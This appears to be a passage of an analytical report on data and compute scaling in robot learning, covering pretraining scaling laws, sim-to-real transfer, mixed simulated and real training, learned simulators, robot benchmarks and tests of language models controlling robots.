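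The scaling law applies to pretraining alone. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how far their predicted hand movements fell from the real ones in 2,000 unseen recordings. The fit was

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

with an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The paper defines D as hours, but the formula then gives a negative loss above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. D is therefore probably in thousands of hours. On that reading the loss falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, a drop of 37%.

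The straight line on a logarithmic scale can't continue for ever either. It reaches zero loss at about 3 million hours, less than a third of what JD.com plans to collect, although rounding in the two printed numbers means the crossing could be anywhere from about 0.8 million to 18 million hours. A power law with an exponent of 0.16 that meets the line at both ends stays within 3% of it in between, but at 10 million hours the power law still gives a loss of about 0.006, while the line is below zero. The near-perfect fit is therefore weak evidence of what happens far beyond 20,000 hours, and Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate.

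NVIDIA measured robot performance separately. It fine-tuned each of the five models, skipping the paired stage, and tested them on a wheeled humanoid with five tasks: rolling a T-shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. For each method it trained two policies and usually gave each policy ten attempts per task. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

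These scores include partial credit. A robot that lifted a single card from the deck earned 0.5 even if it never reached the holder, so 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of attempts succeeded. Each doubling of the data added just under 0.1 on average, and Zheng and colleagues see no diminishing returns in this range. The gain from each additional hour did shrink, however. If the gain per doubling were constant, going from 10,000 hours to 20,000 would add as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but would take ten times as many additional hours.

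The paired stage mattered most when robot data were scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the full training method folded a shirt with 88% success. With the same number of demonstrations for each of three bottles, it unscrewed the caps 55% of the time. Models without either the video pretraining or the paired stage failed. The paired data did include a task similar to shirt folding, towel folding, according to the project page for NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026). Still, a little over 50 hours of paired recordings, only four of them from robots, made 20,000 hours of video much more useful.

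The type of label also mattered. When the researchers pretrained on wrist movements alone, without fingers, the robots did poorly on all the tasks, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. This makes it less likely that just any video of people will work for pretraining. Human pretraining did help a robot with a different body, though. It raised the success rate of Unitree's G1 humanoid, which has three-fingered hands, by more than 30 percentage points on both test tasks.

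### Data and model size in Xiaomi-Robotics-1

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) has the clearest comparison of more data with larger models. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers, and another AI model labelled them all in about two weeks. After pretraining, the company trained the model further on about 10,000 hours of mixed data, including over 7,200 from its own robots.

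The researchers then tested the robots on storing shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas. All these tasks were in the later training data, but the rooms and objects were new. "Failures" in the table is the share of attempts that did not succeed.

| Model size | Pretraining hours | Success | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | none | 26% | 74% |
| 5.1 billion | about 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
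| 5.1 billion | about 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 5.1 billion | about 20,000 | 75% | 25% |
| 2.6 billion | about 20,000 | 61% | 39% |
| 10.5 billion | about 20,000 | 79% | 21% |

Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, failures fell with an exponent of about 0.30, so halving them would take roughly ten times as much data. EgoScale's robot scores give almost the same exponent, 0.29, and both are close to the mean of 0.276 that Sartor and Thompson calculated from earlier papers. If this curve holds, training on all 100,000 hours would cut Xiaomi's failures from 25% to about 15%, and 10 million hours would cut them to about 4%.

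The agreement may be partly luck. The success rates for storing shoes at the three model sizes were 58%, 75% and 92%, which match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If the other tasks also had about 12 attempts each, halving failures could plausibly take anywhere from 5 to 70 times as much data. The six-point gain from 10,000 to 20,000 hours would also be smaller than its standard error of about nine points. An experiment of that size couldn't show whether performance had saturated, though Xiaomi's researchers take the gain as a sign that it hasn't.

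Xiaomi ran these comparisons on only a fifth of its data because of its compute budget, so its scaling measurements don't extend to the headline figure of 100,000 hours. This limit also suggests that not every large company has the compute overhang Epoch describes, at least for research that repeats a training run several times.

More compute would not have helped with the smallest datasets. With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, the validation loss fell and then rose again as the model began to memorise its recordings. EgoScale's models showed a similar pattern at 1,000 and 2,000 hours, while those trained on 10,000 hours or more kept improving until training ended. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained language models on the same text too many times. Developers seem to need about 10,000 hours of recordings before more compute will improve a policy with billions of parameters.

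### Lower loss and better robots

A falling loss is useful to a company only if it makes robots succeed more often. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the loss closely tracked the robot scores. But the correlation comes from five models that differ only in hours of video. Any two things that improve steadily with hours will correlate, so the result doesn't show that loss would correctly rank models that differ in size, design or training method. The loss and the robot scores also didn't improve in proportion. The loss fell by 37%, while the distance from a perfect robot score fell by 59%, from 0.70 to 0.29.

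Xiaomi's validation loss and robot tests suggest different conclusions about whether data or model size matters more. Changing the amount of data affected validation loss more than changing the model size did, and the researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*. In the robot tests, however, a model four times larger cut the failure rate from 39% to 21%, and eight times more data cut it from 47% to 25%, almost the same proportion. If anything, model size did more for each doubling. The numbers of attempts are too small to be sure, but the robot tests give little support to the headline.

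A policy with a lower loss can control a robot worse. Suppose an obstacle stands in front of the arm, and half of the demonstrators pass it 10 centimetres to the left and half 10 centimetres to the right. A policy that always predicts the middle drives the arm into the obstacle, but it is wrong by only 10 centimetres each time, for a squared error of 100. A policy that picks a side at random avoids the obstacle and has an average squared error of 200, because it is exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 centimetres the other half.

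EgoScale's measure is susceptible to this problem. Zheng and colleagues drew 16 predictions from the model at each moment and compared their average with the recording. A robot normally carries out a single prediction, so the average can match the recording more closely than the robot's actions would.

Averaging the loss over time can also hide errors during delicate contact. Of the 400 recorded moments in a 20-second demonstration, perhaps 20 involve delicate contact. If extra training cut the error by 30% at the other 380 moments and doubled it at those 20, the overall loss would fall by about 23%, but the robot would be more likely to drop the cup.

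Generalist tries to correct for the first problem by reporting a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which rises when a policy proposes movements unlike those that people made. It pretrained models on eight datasets and scored each on both measures. On the group of tasks closest to customers' work, the dataset that gave the highest prediction error gave the lowest reverse KL. The differences are small, with the best and worst prediction errors about 4% apart. Generalist says that models with low scores on both measures tend to fine-tune better, and that a model with high prediction error but low reverse KL may respond better to reinforcement learning. It gives no robot success rates for the eight datasets.

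Validation loss is still useful. In all the comparisons where a company changed only the quantity of data, loss and robot performance improved together, and checking loss is by far the easier way to notice that a training run has gone wrong. But loss is a poor basis for forecasting when robots will be reliable enough to sell. Lin et al. and Xu et al. had already reached a similar conclusion in smaller experiments.

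### Comparing the runs

| Run | Pretraining data | Parameters | Robot result | More data needed to halve robot error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | 270,000 hours, people with wearable devices | up to 7 billion | 64% average success on three tasks | not published |
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours, first-person video | not given | average score of 0.71 on five tasks | about 11 times |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 hours, people with wearable devices | not given | 99% average success on the same three tasks as GEN-0 | not published |
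| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | over 100,000 hours, handheld grippers; 20,000 in the scaling tests | 2.6 to 10.5 billion | 75% success on four tasks in new rooms; 79% for the largest model | about 10 times |

The robot results can't be ranked against each other. Generalist's robots repeated one short task in a setting they had practised in, Xiaomi's were tested in unfamiliar rooms, and NVIDIA gave credit for unfinished work. Each company also chose its own tasks, which can greatly affect the results. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of attempts on the company's own tasks, but in only 14% on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark from another group. Part of that drop comes from the move to simulation, and part from RoboDojo's harder tasks, which test memory and open-ended instructions. Xiaomi's model was still the best of the ten that the company compared on RoboDojo, and the next best succeeded in about 9%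 of attempts.

Outsiders also need to know how close a test is to the training data. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence was criticised in April 2026 because its π0.7 model's apparent generalisation may have been recall of similar training examples. Settling such a dispute requires searching the training set, which companies rarely allow. NVIDIA did disclose that its model was trained on towels before shirts.

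It is also unclear whether the industry needs labelled movements or very large models. The Decoder reports that Orca, from China's BAAI research institute, learned from 125,000 hours of video without movement labels and matched Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on five manipulation tasks. If this holds more widely, there is much more usable video than the labelled collections suggest, although NVIDIA's wrist-only result suggests that tasks that depend on fingers do need labelled movements.

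A start-up released a robot model with 50 billion parameters in October 2026 (Koetsier, 2026, *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*). A month earlier, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model, built on one the company had trained on video, images and sound. It took first place on RoboLab-120, a public robot benchmark, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model, and ran up to 3.95 times as fast. Parameter counts alone are therefore a weak guide to which robot model is better.

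Few outsiders have repeated any of the companies' tests, but doing so is becoming easier. Black Forest Labs published its model's weights, and Xiaomi has promised to release its code and trained models. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced Dream-1, which the company says can control two-armed robots with simple grippers that it was not trained on, without fine-tuning. Dream Labs rents the model to the public from $3 an hour and says a capable pair of arms costs as little as $2,000, so outsiders with that much money can test it on tasks they choose and record how often it fails. Generalist opened GEN-1 only to early-access partners at launch, so an independent tester would first need the company's permission.

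## Experiments that train in simulation and test on real robots

Fan's idea that compute can become data holds only if policies trained in simulation also work on real robots. If they do, the spare compute that Epoch AI describes could replace much of the recording that companies now pay people to do, though how much depends on the task. Robots can already learn to walk and run on flat ground in simulation, but policies that handle objects lose much more performance on the real robot, and the best results still use some real recordings.

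### From a physics model to a real robot

Robots trained in simulation usually learn by trial and error instead of copying an operator. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes each step of the process for a five-fingered hand that OpenAI taught to solve the puzzle.

Engineers first build a physics model by entering the shapes, masses and joints of the robot and the objects it handles. Software then calculates the forces between them and their next positions, many times per simulated second. OpenAI modeled its cube as 26 small blocks linked by joints. For the hand, the team sent the same commands to the real and simulated versions and adjusted the simulated one until its joints moved in much the same way.

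Next, 920 machines with 32 processor cores each ran copies of the simulation in parallel. The policy earned points, called reward, for moving the cube closer to the next goal, plus 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. The training algorithm then adjusted the policy's weights to make higher-scoring movements more likely.

To keep the policy from learning the quirks of one simulator, the team gave each copy of the simulation its own friction, gravity, object size, motor delay and sensor noise, so that the real hand would be, in effect, one more variation. This technique is called domain randomization.

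Training began in a single simulated environment that matched the real hand as closely as possible. The software repeatedly tested the policy with one property, such as the cube's mass, at the edge of its range. The range widened if the policy did well and narrowed if it did badly. By the end, the cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from about 60% to 140% of its strength on Earth. A separate network, which located the cube in camera images, learned from rendered pictures with random lighting, textures and camera positions. The team copied both networks to the real robot without further training.

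### Walking and whole-body movement

Humanoid controllers have usually been small networks trained on a few chips for one task, with a hand-designed reward. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) tested whether one general controller would improve with scale. Instead of using a separate reward for each task, the team trained the controller on a single task, copying recorded human movement. Each frame of a recording gives the controller a pose to match, so it gets feedback throughout training, whether the recorded person is walking, dancing or swinging a sword.

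The training runs used 4 million to 100 million frames of motion capture, networks of 1.2 million to 42 million parameters, and about 2,000 to 21,000 chip-hours. Increasing the data, network size or compute improved success on kinds of movement absent from training. The smallest network failed 2.0% of the time and the largest 0.4%. The biggest run used 128 chips for a week, which would cost about $42,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

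The team then ran 124 motions on a real Unitree G1. The simulated robot completed all of them and the real one completed 123. With one attempt per motion, the true failure rate could be as high as 4%. An attempt counted as a failure if the height of the robot's trunk, hands or feet strayed more than 25 centimetres from the recording, so the measure mostly detects falls.

Whether more compute helped depended on the training task. OpenHomie, a controller trained to walk at a commanded speed, stopped improving beyond 8 chips, while SONIC continued to improve. In a simulated test at speeds up to 5 metres a second, OpenHomie stayed upright in 43% of runs and SONIC in 98.5%. SONIC was almost always stable up to about 4 metres a second, a running pace, but a simulated test can't establish how fast the real robot runs. The comparison fits Levine's view that researchers have to find a design that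 scales before more chips are useful.

SONIC trained in simulation, but it learned by copying 700 hours of human movement, so only part of its data came from compute. The team removed motions that the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs and sitting down, so the results don't cover stairs.

The robot also needed human demonstrations to learn to use its hands. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on 200 to 3,900 teleoperated recordings per task and used it to direct the simulation-trained controller. The real robot averaged 75% success on five tasks, with 10 to 20 attempts at each. It put an apple on a plate in 90% of attempts, but succeeded in only 60% at picking up a can, carrying it to a pedal bin, stepping on the pedal and throwing the can in.

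### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI trained a robot hand for about 13,000 simulated years, or 114 million hours, all with a single object. That is more than ten times as many hours as JD.com plans to record.

The best policy then made ten attempts on the real hand at a hard scramble that required 43 moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube. It finished twice and got at least halfway six times. In these attempts, sensors built into the cube reported the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the policy got halfway twice and never finished. If every move was equally likely to succeed, finishing 43 in a fifth of attempts implies a success rate of about 96% per move, so a robot can be fairly reliable at each step and still fail most long tasks.

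The team compared training methods on a simpler task, turning a block to a new position up to 50 times in a row. The table gives the average number of successful turns.

| Randomization | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically widening ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically widening ranges, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

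Of the two policies with equal training time, the one that did slightly better in simulation did far worse on the real hand. Each real average comes from only ten attempts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that simulated scores predict real performance poorly. Transfer was also fragile. An older policy that averaged 18.8 turns in OpenAI's previous study averaged only 4.0 when the team reran it after changing the hand and the simulation.

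The policy also seems to have adapted during each attempt. Its network had a memory, and in simulation its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the policy slowed down again and then recovered.

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in 2020 and confirmed the decision in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that a lack of data had held the research back, while other areas of AI had plenty. His team could generate as much simulated experience as its computers allowed, so his explanation is evidence against the idea that compute can simply replace data.

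### Why the gap is wider for hands

Simulators are least accurate when modelling contact. In SONIC's tests, the average position error of the upper body was 21.8 millimetres in simulation and 22.2 on the real robot, while the error at the feet rose from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres. Luo and colleagues attribute the increase at the feet to the difficulty of placing a foot precisely under real contact forces.

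A walking robot can tolerate such errors because it touches one hard, flat surface, and a foot that lands five centimetres from its target will usually still hold the robot up. A hand that far off will miss a cup. Hands also handle objects whose weight, shape and surface the simulator can only approximate.

Friction shows the difference in numbers. A gripper with two fingers holds an object only if

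2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

where μ is the coefficient of friction, N the force from each finger, m the object's mass and g the strength of gravity. A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator sets μ at 0.8, each finger must press with at least 1.8 newtons, and a policy that learns to use 2.5 will lift the mug. If the real value is 0.4, each finger needs 3.7 newtons and the mug falls. Ordinary walking needs a coefficient of only about 0.2, so the same mistake wouldn't make the robot slip. Randomizing friction would teach the policy to press harder, which works for a mug but may crush a paper cup.

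Soft objects and liquids are even harder to simulate because they have no fixed shape. The Rubik's cube is slightly elastic, and Akkaya and colleagues wrote that they had no way to capture this elasticity accurately. They also had to add motor delay and slack in the joints, which the simulator left out.

Cameras add another source of error. SONIC's controller needs no cameras because it senses only the robot's own joints, rotation and tilt, but OpenAI's hand relied on them to locate the cube. Without randomization in training, the hand's vision network had an average error in the cube's orientation of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

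SONIC and OpenAI's hand are six years apart, so some of the difference between them comes from improvements in simulators and training methods. The errors at SONIC's feet are stronger evidence than this comparison that contact is the problem, because they come from one robot running one policy.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

A developer who can't make the simulator accurate enough can add some real data. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, used behaviour cloning on both kinds of demonstration at once and minimised

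L = α × L_sim + (1 − α) × L_real

where L_sim and L_real are the errors on simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the share of training examples that come from simulation.

Researchers tested a single arm and a humanoid on six real tasks, such as moving objects from a counter to a sink, closing a cabinet door and pouring a ball from a cup into a bowl. People recorded 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. The simulated demonstrations were also based on human ones. For the arm, operators performed each task 100 times in the simulator, and software recombined pieces of these demonstrations into 10,000 new ones.

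| Training data | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 45.3% |
| Real, plus existing simulations of other kitchen and tabletop tasks | 76.8% |
| Real, plus simulations built to resemble the task | 81.1% |
| Real, plus both | 83.2% |

One task accounts for much of the average gain of 38 percentage points. Success at closing the door rose from 10% to 100%, and without that task the average gain would be 27 points. That is still large, and the existing simulations needed very little new work. The variety in the simulated data also helped the real robots. In a cup task with objects absent from the real demonstrations, the humanoid succeeded 10% of the time after training on real data alone and 80% after training on a mixture of real and simulated data.

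The best mixture on the humanoid's cup task was 99% simulated. The team had 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, so in an even mixture the policy would see each real demonstration about 50 times as often as each simulated one, and would probably start to memorise the real ones. At 99%, it sees each real demonstration about half as often as each simulated one. When the simulated share rose above 99%, success fell from 95% to as low as 60%, so the small share of real data mattered. *HyperSim* (2026) describes the same approach, with the simulated share, α, set slightly below 1.

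Cutting the number of simulated demonstrations from 1,000 to 100 lowered success on the cup task from 95% to 75%. On another humanoid task, simulated data still helped even with 400 real demonstrations. These results support the view that compute can partly replace human work by multiplying a small amount of it. Most of the tasks were picking things up and putting them down, so the results don't extend to the hardest kinds of contact. Maddukuri and colleagues left precise insertion for later work and say that soft objects and liquids remain difficult to simulate accurately.

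### Simulators that learn from video

Frontier models might eventually write better physics simulators, as Michael suggests. NVIDIA has also tried training a world model to act as the simulator. The model predicts the next video frames from the current frame and the robot's movement, so nobody has to write equations for cloth or water.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on 44,711 hours of first-person human video. The counts of objects, tasks and scenes match those NVIDIA's researchers gave for EgoScale, so the two collections probably overlap. Most of the video had no movement labels, so a separate network compressed the change between successive frames into 32 numbers, which stood in for the action. The world model learned to predict video from those numbers. The team then fine-tuned it on recordings from a real robot, using the robot's actual commands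 instead of the 32 numbers.

Most of the human video added surprisingly little. In one experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on different amounts of it and measured how closely each version's predictions matched real recordings of a robot with unfamiliar objects, using peak signal-to-noise ratio (in decibels, where higher is better).

| Human video in training | Score |
|---|---|
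| None | 18.27 |
| 55 hours from NVIDIA's laboratory | 18.62 |
| 884 hours, with a public dataset added | 18.71 |
| 44,711 hours, with crowdsourced video added | 18.72 |

The first 55 hours cut the squared error by about 8%, and the last 43,827 hours cut it by less than half a percent. Adding those last hours also made two other measures of image quality slightly worse. The training runs were short, and pixel accuracy may miss improvements in physics. When volunteers compared a larger, longer-trained version with a model that had seen no human video, they preferred the larger version's physics 73.5% of the time. Still, the experiment gives little evidence that a learned simulator's quality comes from tens of thousands of extra hours.

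DreamDojo can be useful for testing policies. Its developers tested several saved versions of one fruit-packing policy on a real robot and in video that DreamDojo generated of the same 20 scenes. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.995, which is impressive, although saved versions from one training run can differ so much that they are easy to rank. DreamDojo often gave higher success rates than the real robot because it is poor at generating subtle failures.

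DreamDojo also helped a robot choose its movements. Five versions of a policy each proposed a movement, it predicted the result of each, and another network picked the most promising one. In ten scenes, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single version.

Neither test involved training a policy inside the world model, which turning compute into data would require. Training by trial and error in a simulator that understates failure is risky, since the policy could learn movements that succeed only in the generated video. The fast version of DreamDojo produces 10.81 frames a second on one chip, about the rate at which the team sampled its robot videos. An hour of simulated experience would therefore take about an hour of chip time and cost about $2, far less than an hour of teleoperation. But simulating the 114 million hours of experience that OpenAI's hand needed would cost about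 $230 million.

### The 89% and 12% figures

A widely repeated comparison seems to measure the sim-to-real gap directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says in its highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", compared with 89.4% in simulation. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) repeats the 12% and gives folding clothes and washing dishes as example tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* summarized the comparison as robots doing well in the lab but poorly at home.

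Both numbers come from simulation. The 89.4% is the best result on RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking objects. The 12.4% is the share of tasks that the winning team fully completed in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which is based on BEHAVIOR-1K. The body of the same AI Index describes BEHAVIOR-1K as a simulation benchmark.

The two tests differ mainly in length and difficulty. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the winning entry, BEHAVIOR tasks took 6.6 minutes on average and involved moving around a house and using two arms. A robot can score lower on a long task without being less skilled. If it completed each step 89.4% of the time, it would finish a task of 19 such steps about 12% of the time. Measuring the sim-to-real gap requires testing the same policy on the same task in simulation and on a real robot, as in SONIC and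 OpenAI's block task.

The 12% figure is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's second-placed entry in the 2026 challenge fully completed the task in 41.2% of attempts. That challenge had 100 tasks instead of 50 and a tighter time limit. The team built its policy on Cosmos 3, an NVIDIA model that predicts both video and robot movements.

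The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026, with 27.3%. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain that they spent most of their effort on longer and more efficient training, because they had run out of time to train the earlier model while its loss was still falling. On the 50 tasks shared by both challenges, with the same demonstrations, their partial-credit score rose from 0.260 to 0.371. They also changed other parts of the design, but the result suggests that compute can be a scarce input even in robotics.

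They also let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 tasks where their own policy was weak. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.639 and the policy averaged 0.108. He and colleagues cite another team whose system used GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks and completed 37%, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task, while the people who recorded the demonstrations needed about six minutes.

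## Tests of robots and records of robots at work

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated the best available robot on each of 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They counted only robots that sense, decide and move without a person in control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted motions.

For each task, they considered reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer (performance with new objects and in new places), then gave the task one of five ratings.

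| Rating | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | robots have shown only fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | individual skills work, under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | most of the skills work reasonably reliably in controlled settings | sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
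| Pilot deployment | real use, limited in place or scope | carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | commercial use with proven value | picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

Eleven of the 14 tasks consist mainly of handling objects, and only warehouse picking had reached production. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Package sorting was a level or two below production. A humanoid from Figure sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

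Laundry had the same rating as package sorting. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans, and its robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. In open space, one robot inserted four types of rigid connector every time, taking 27 seconds for each, but nobody had tried cabling a whole PC, where the case is cramped and the cables bend. In the best furniture demonstration, a Berkeley robot held planks in position while a person drove the screws.

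Rivière and Denain conclude that poor transfer, more than low speed, keeps robots that work in demonstrations from being deployed. A robot can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day, and a home robot can work while its owner is out. But a robot that can turn only one key in one lock is of little use, and a conventional machine will usually do a single fixed job better.

This finding partly reflects how they defined the tasks. For cooking, a robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which they acknowledge is a harder test than the one for furniture assembly. Their evidence also comes mostly from company demonstrations, published papers and interviews, not their own tests. Even so, the finding is consistent with the pattern among deployed robots, because warehouses can arrange the site around the machine. It is also consistent with the pooled experiments that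 Sartor and Thompson analysed, in which extra data reduced failures most slowly on unfamiliar tasks.

The ratings give only limited support to the idea that more data and compute lead to commercial use of robots. Every leading company attempting the hardest tasks starts from a large pretrained model, but the tasks robots already do commercially are simpler, and purpose-built systems do them well. By early 2026, pretraining had expanded what robots could do in demonstrations more than what they did in paid work.

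### Reliability over many steps and many repetitions

Small failure rates at each step build up over a long task, as OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand showed. If a robot succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, and one failure ruins the attempt, it finishes with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time, and at 95% per step, 36% of the time. To finish that task 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of steps.

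Retrying failed steps makes a robot much more likely to finish a long task. A robot that succeeds at a step 95% of the time, notices its failures and gets one more try will complete the step 99.75% of the time, and so finish about 95% of 20-step tasks. This assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first and that the failure did no damage, as when a robot drops a towel rather than an egg. Rivière and Denain consider cooking especially hard partly because its timing leaves no chance to correct mistakes.

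Many repetitions are also needed to measure reliability. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, the highest failure rate f that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

which is close to f = 3/n. The 86 T-shirts that GEN-1 folded in a row therefore allow a failure rate of up to about 3.5%, or one shirt in 29.

| Successes in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
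| 10 | 26% |
| 86 | 3.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits hold only for the conditions of the test. Folding 86 similar shirts on one table under the same lights provides little evidence of a robot's failure rate in another room.

A few percentage points of reliability can decide whether a robot pays for itself. Suppose a robot handles 100 items an hour for 20 hours a day, and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure. At 99% reliability, it fails 20 times a day and needs 40 minutes of help. At 95%, it fails 100 times and needs three hours and 20 minutes. The robot in the earlier break-even example would lose money if it needed more than two hours of help a day.

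### Public tests of robot policies

Shared benchmarks make comparisons fairer because every developer faces the same tasks. RoboChallenge, a public benchmark, has 30 tasks for real robots at a fixed table. Its organisers supply recordings so that teams can fine-tune their models, then run the submitted models themselves and publish video of the attempts. Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip had the highest success rate among general-purpose models, at 45%, and the next best had 37%, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (June 2026).

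Alibaba's team used no proprietary data. Of its 38,100 hours of training data, about 11,400 came from public robot datasets, some of them simulated, and 1,900 were public human video. The team made the other 24,800 hours by using software to replace the people in that video with 15 kinds of two-armed robot. Nearly two-thirds of the training data therefore repeats the activity in the human video, with robot arms in place of human ones.

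The Qwen Team credits the result to converting all these recordings into a common format. For example, the team expressed movements relative to the camera, so that motions that look alike on different robots have similar numbers. The team argues that without this step, more data from mixed sources causes interference. XYZ Embodied AI had the same trouble with its mixed recordings.

The team also argues that most standard benchmarks can't show whether pretraining worked. On tests that resemble the training data, models without large-scale robot pretraining match or beat pretrained ones. Alibaba has an interest in promoting tests that suit its model, but the Toyota experiments support the argument. In those experiments, pretraining helped most after the researchers altered the scenes.

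*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of abilities. Its 42 simulated tasks cover generalisation, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions, and it has 18 real tasks on three kinds of robot. In one memory task, an object disappears along a conveyor and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. For the real tests, the researchers standardised the robots, the lighting and the way the scene is reset, and developers connect their policies remotely. A non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard without commercial funding.

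Independent management matters because companies have begun to care about their rankings. On RoboArena, another real-robot benchmark, volunteers compare pairs of policies. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as judges but often didn't complete their assigned evaluations, and treats this as benchmark hacking.

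Few benchmarks measure what a warehouse manager would want to know, such as throughput and reliability. PhAIL, a test in which a robot arm moves items from one bin to another, measures both over hundreds of runs. *Introducing PhAIL* criticizes other benchmarks for reporting success rates on household chores. A contest at the 2026 ICRA conference also used factory-style work: turning metal parts the right way round, loading bottles, and scanning and sorting parcels. Only one of 48 teams earned full marks on a task with real robots, according to 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026).

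### Language models at the controls

In 2026 several groups tested whether general-purpose language models could control robots. Michael had raised this possibility in August, a month after *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported mostly discouraging results from a test for Anthropic.

Researchers asked models from several companies to move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received new pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors. The best model finished 5.5% of the tasks and several finished none. The models often identified the right action but could not locate objects precisely. When the researchers added a cursor that reported the distance to any point in the picture, the success rate of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

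Berman and colleagues also let the language models supervise MolmoAct, an existing VLA. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. This worked much better than direct control, but MolmoAct did worse with every supervisor than it did alone, partly because the supervisors overruled good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do alone, the strongest language models sometimes succeeded. A supervisor therefore seems to help only when the policy it supervises can't do the task alone.

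Legged robots were even harder for the models to control. No model ever got a collapsed simulated humanoid to stand up. The researchers paused the simulator while the models computed each decision, because real-time control would have required about 83 decisions a second and the models made fewer than one every two seconds. On a real four-legged robot, no model completed a loop of an office corridor.

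GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, soon made the results for direct control out of date. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it could specify the gripper's positions itself and was briefly the highest-ranked model on RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5. But it paused for seconds between movements. Chong Zhang, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might come to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted this because Astra reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot itself.

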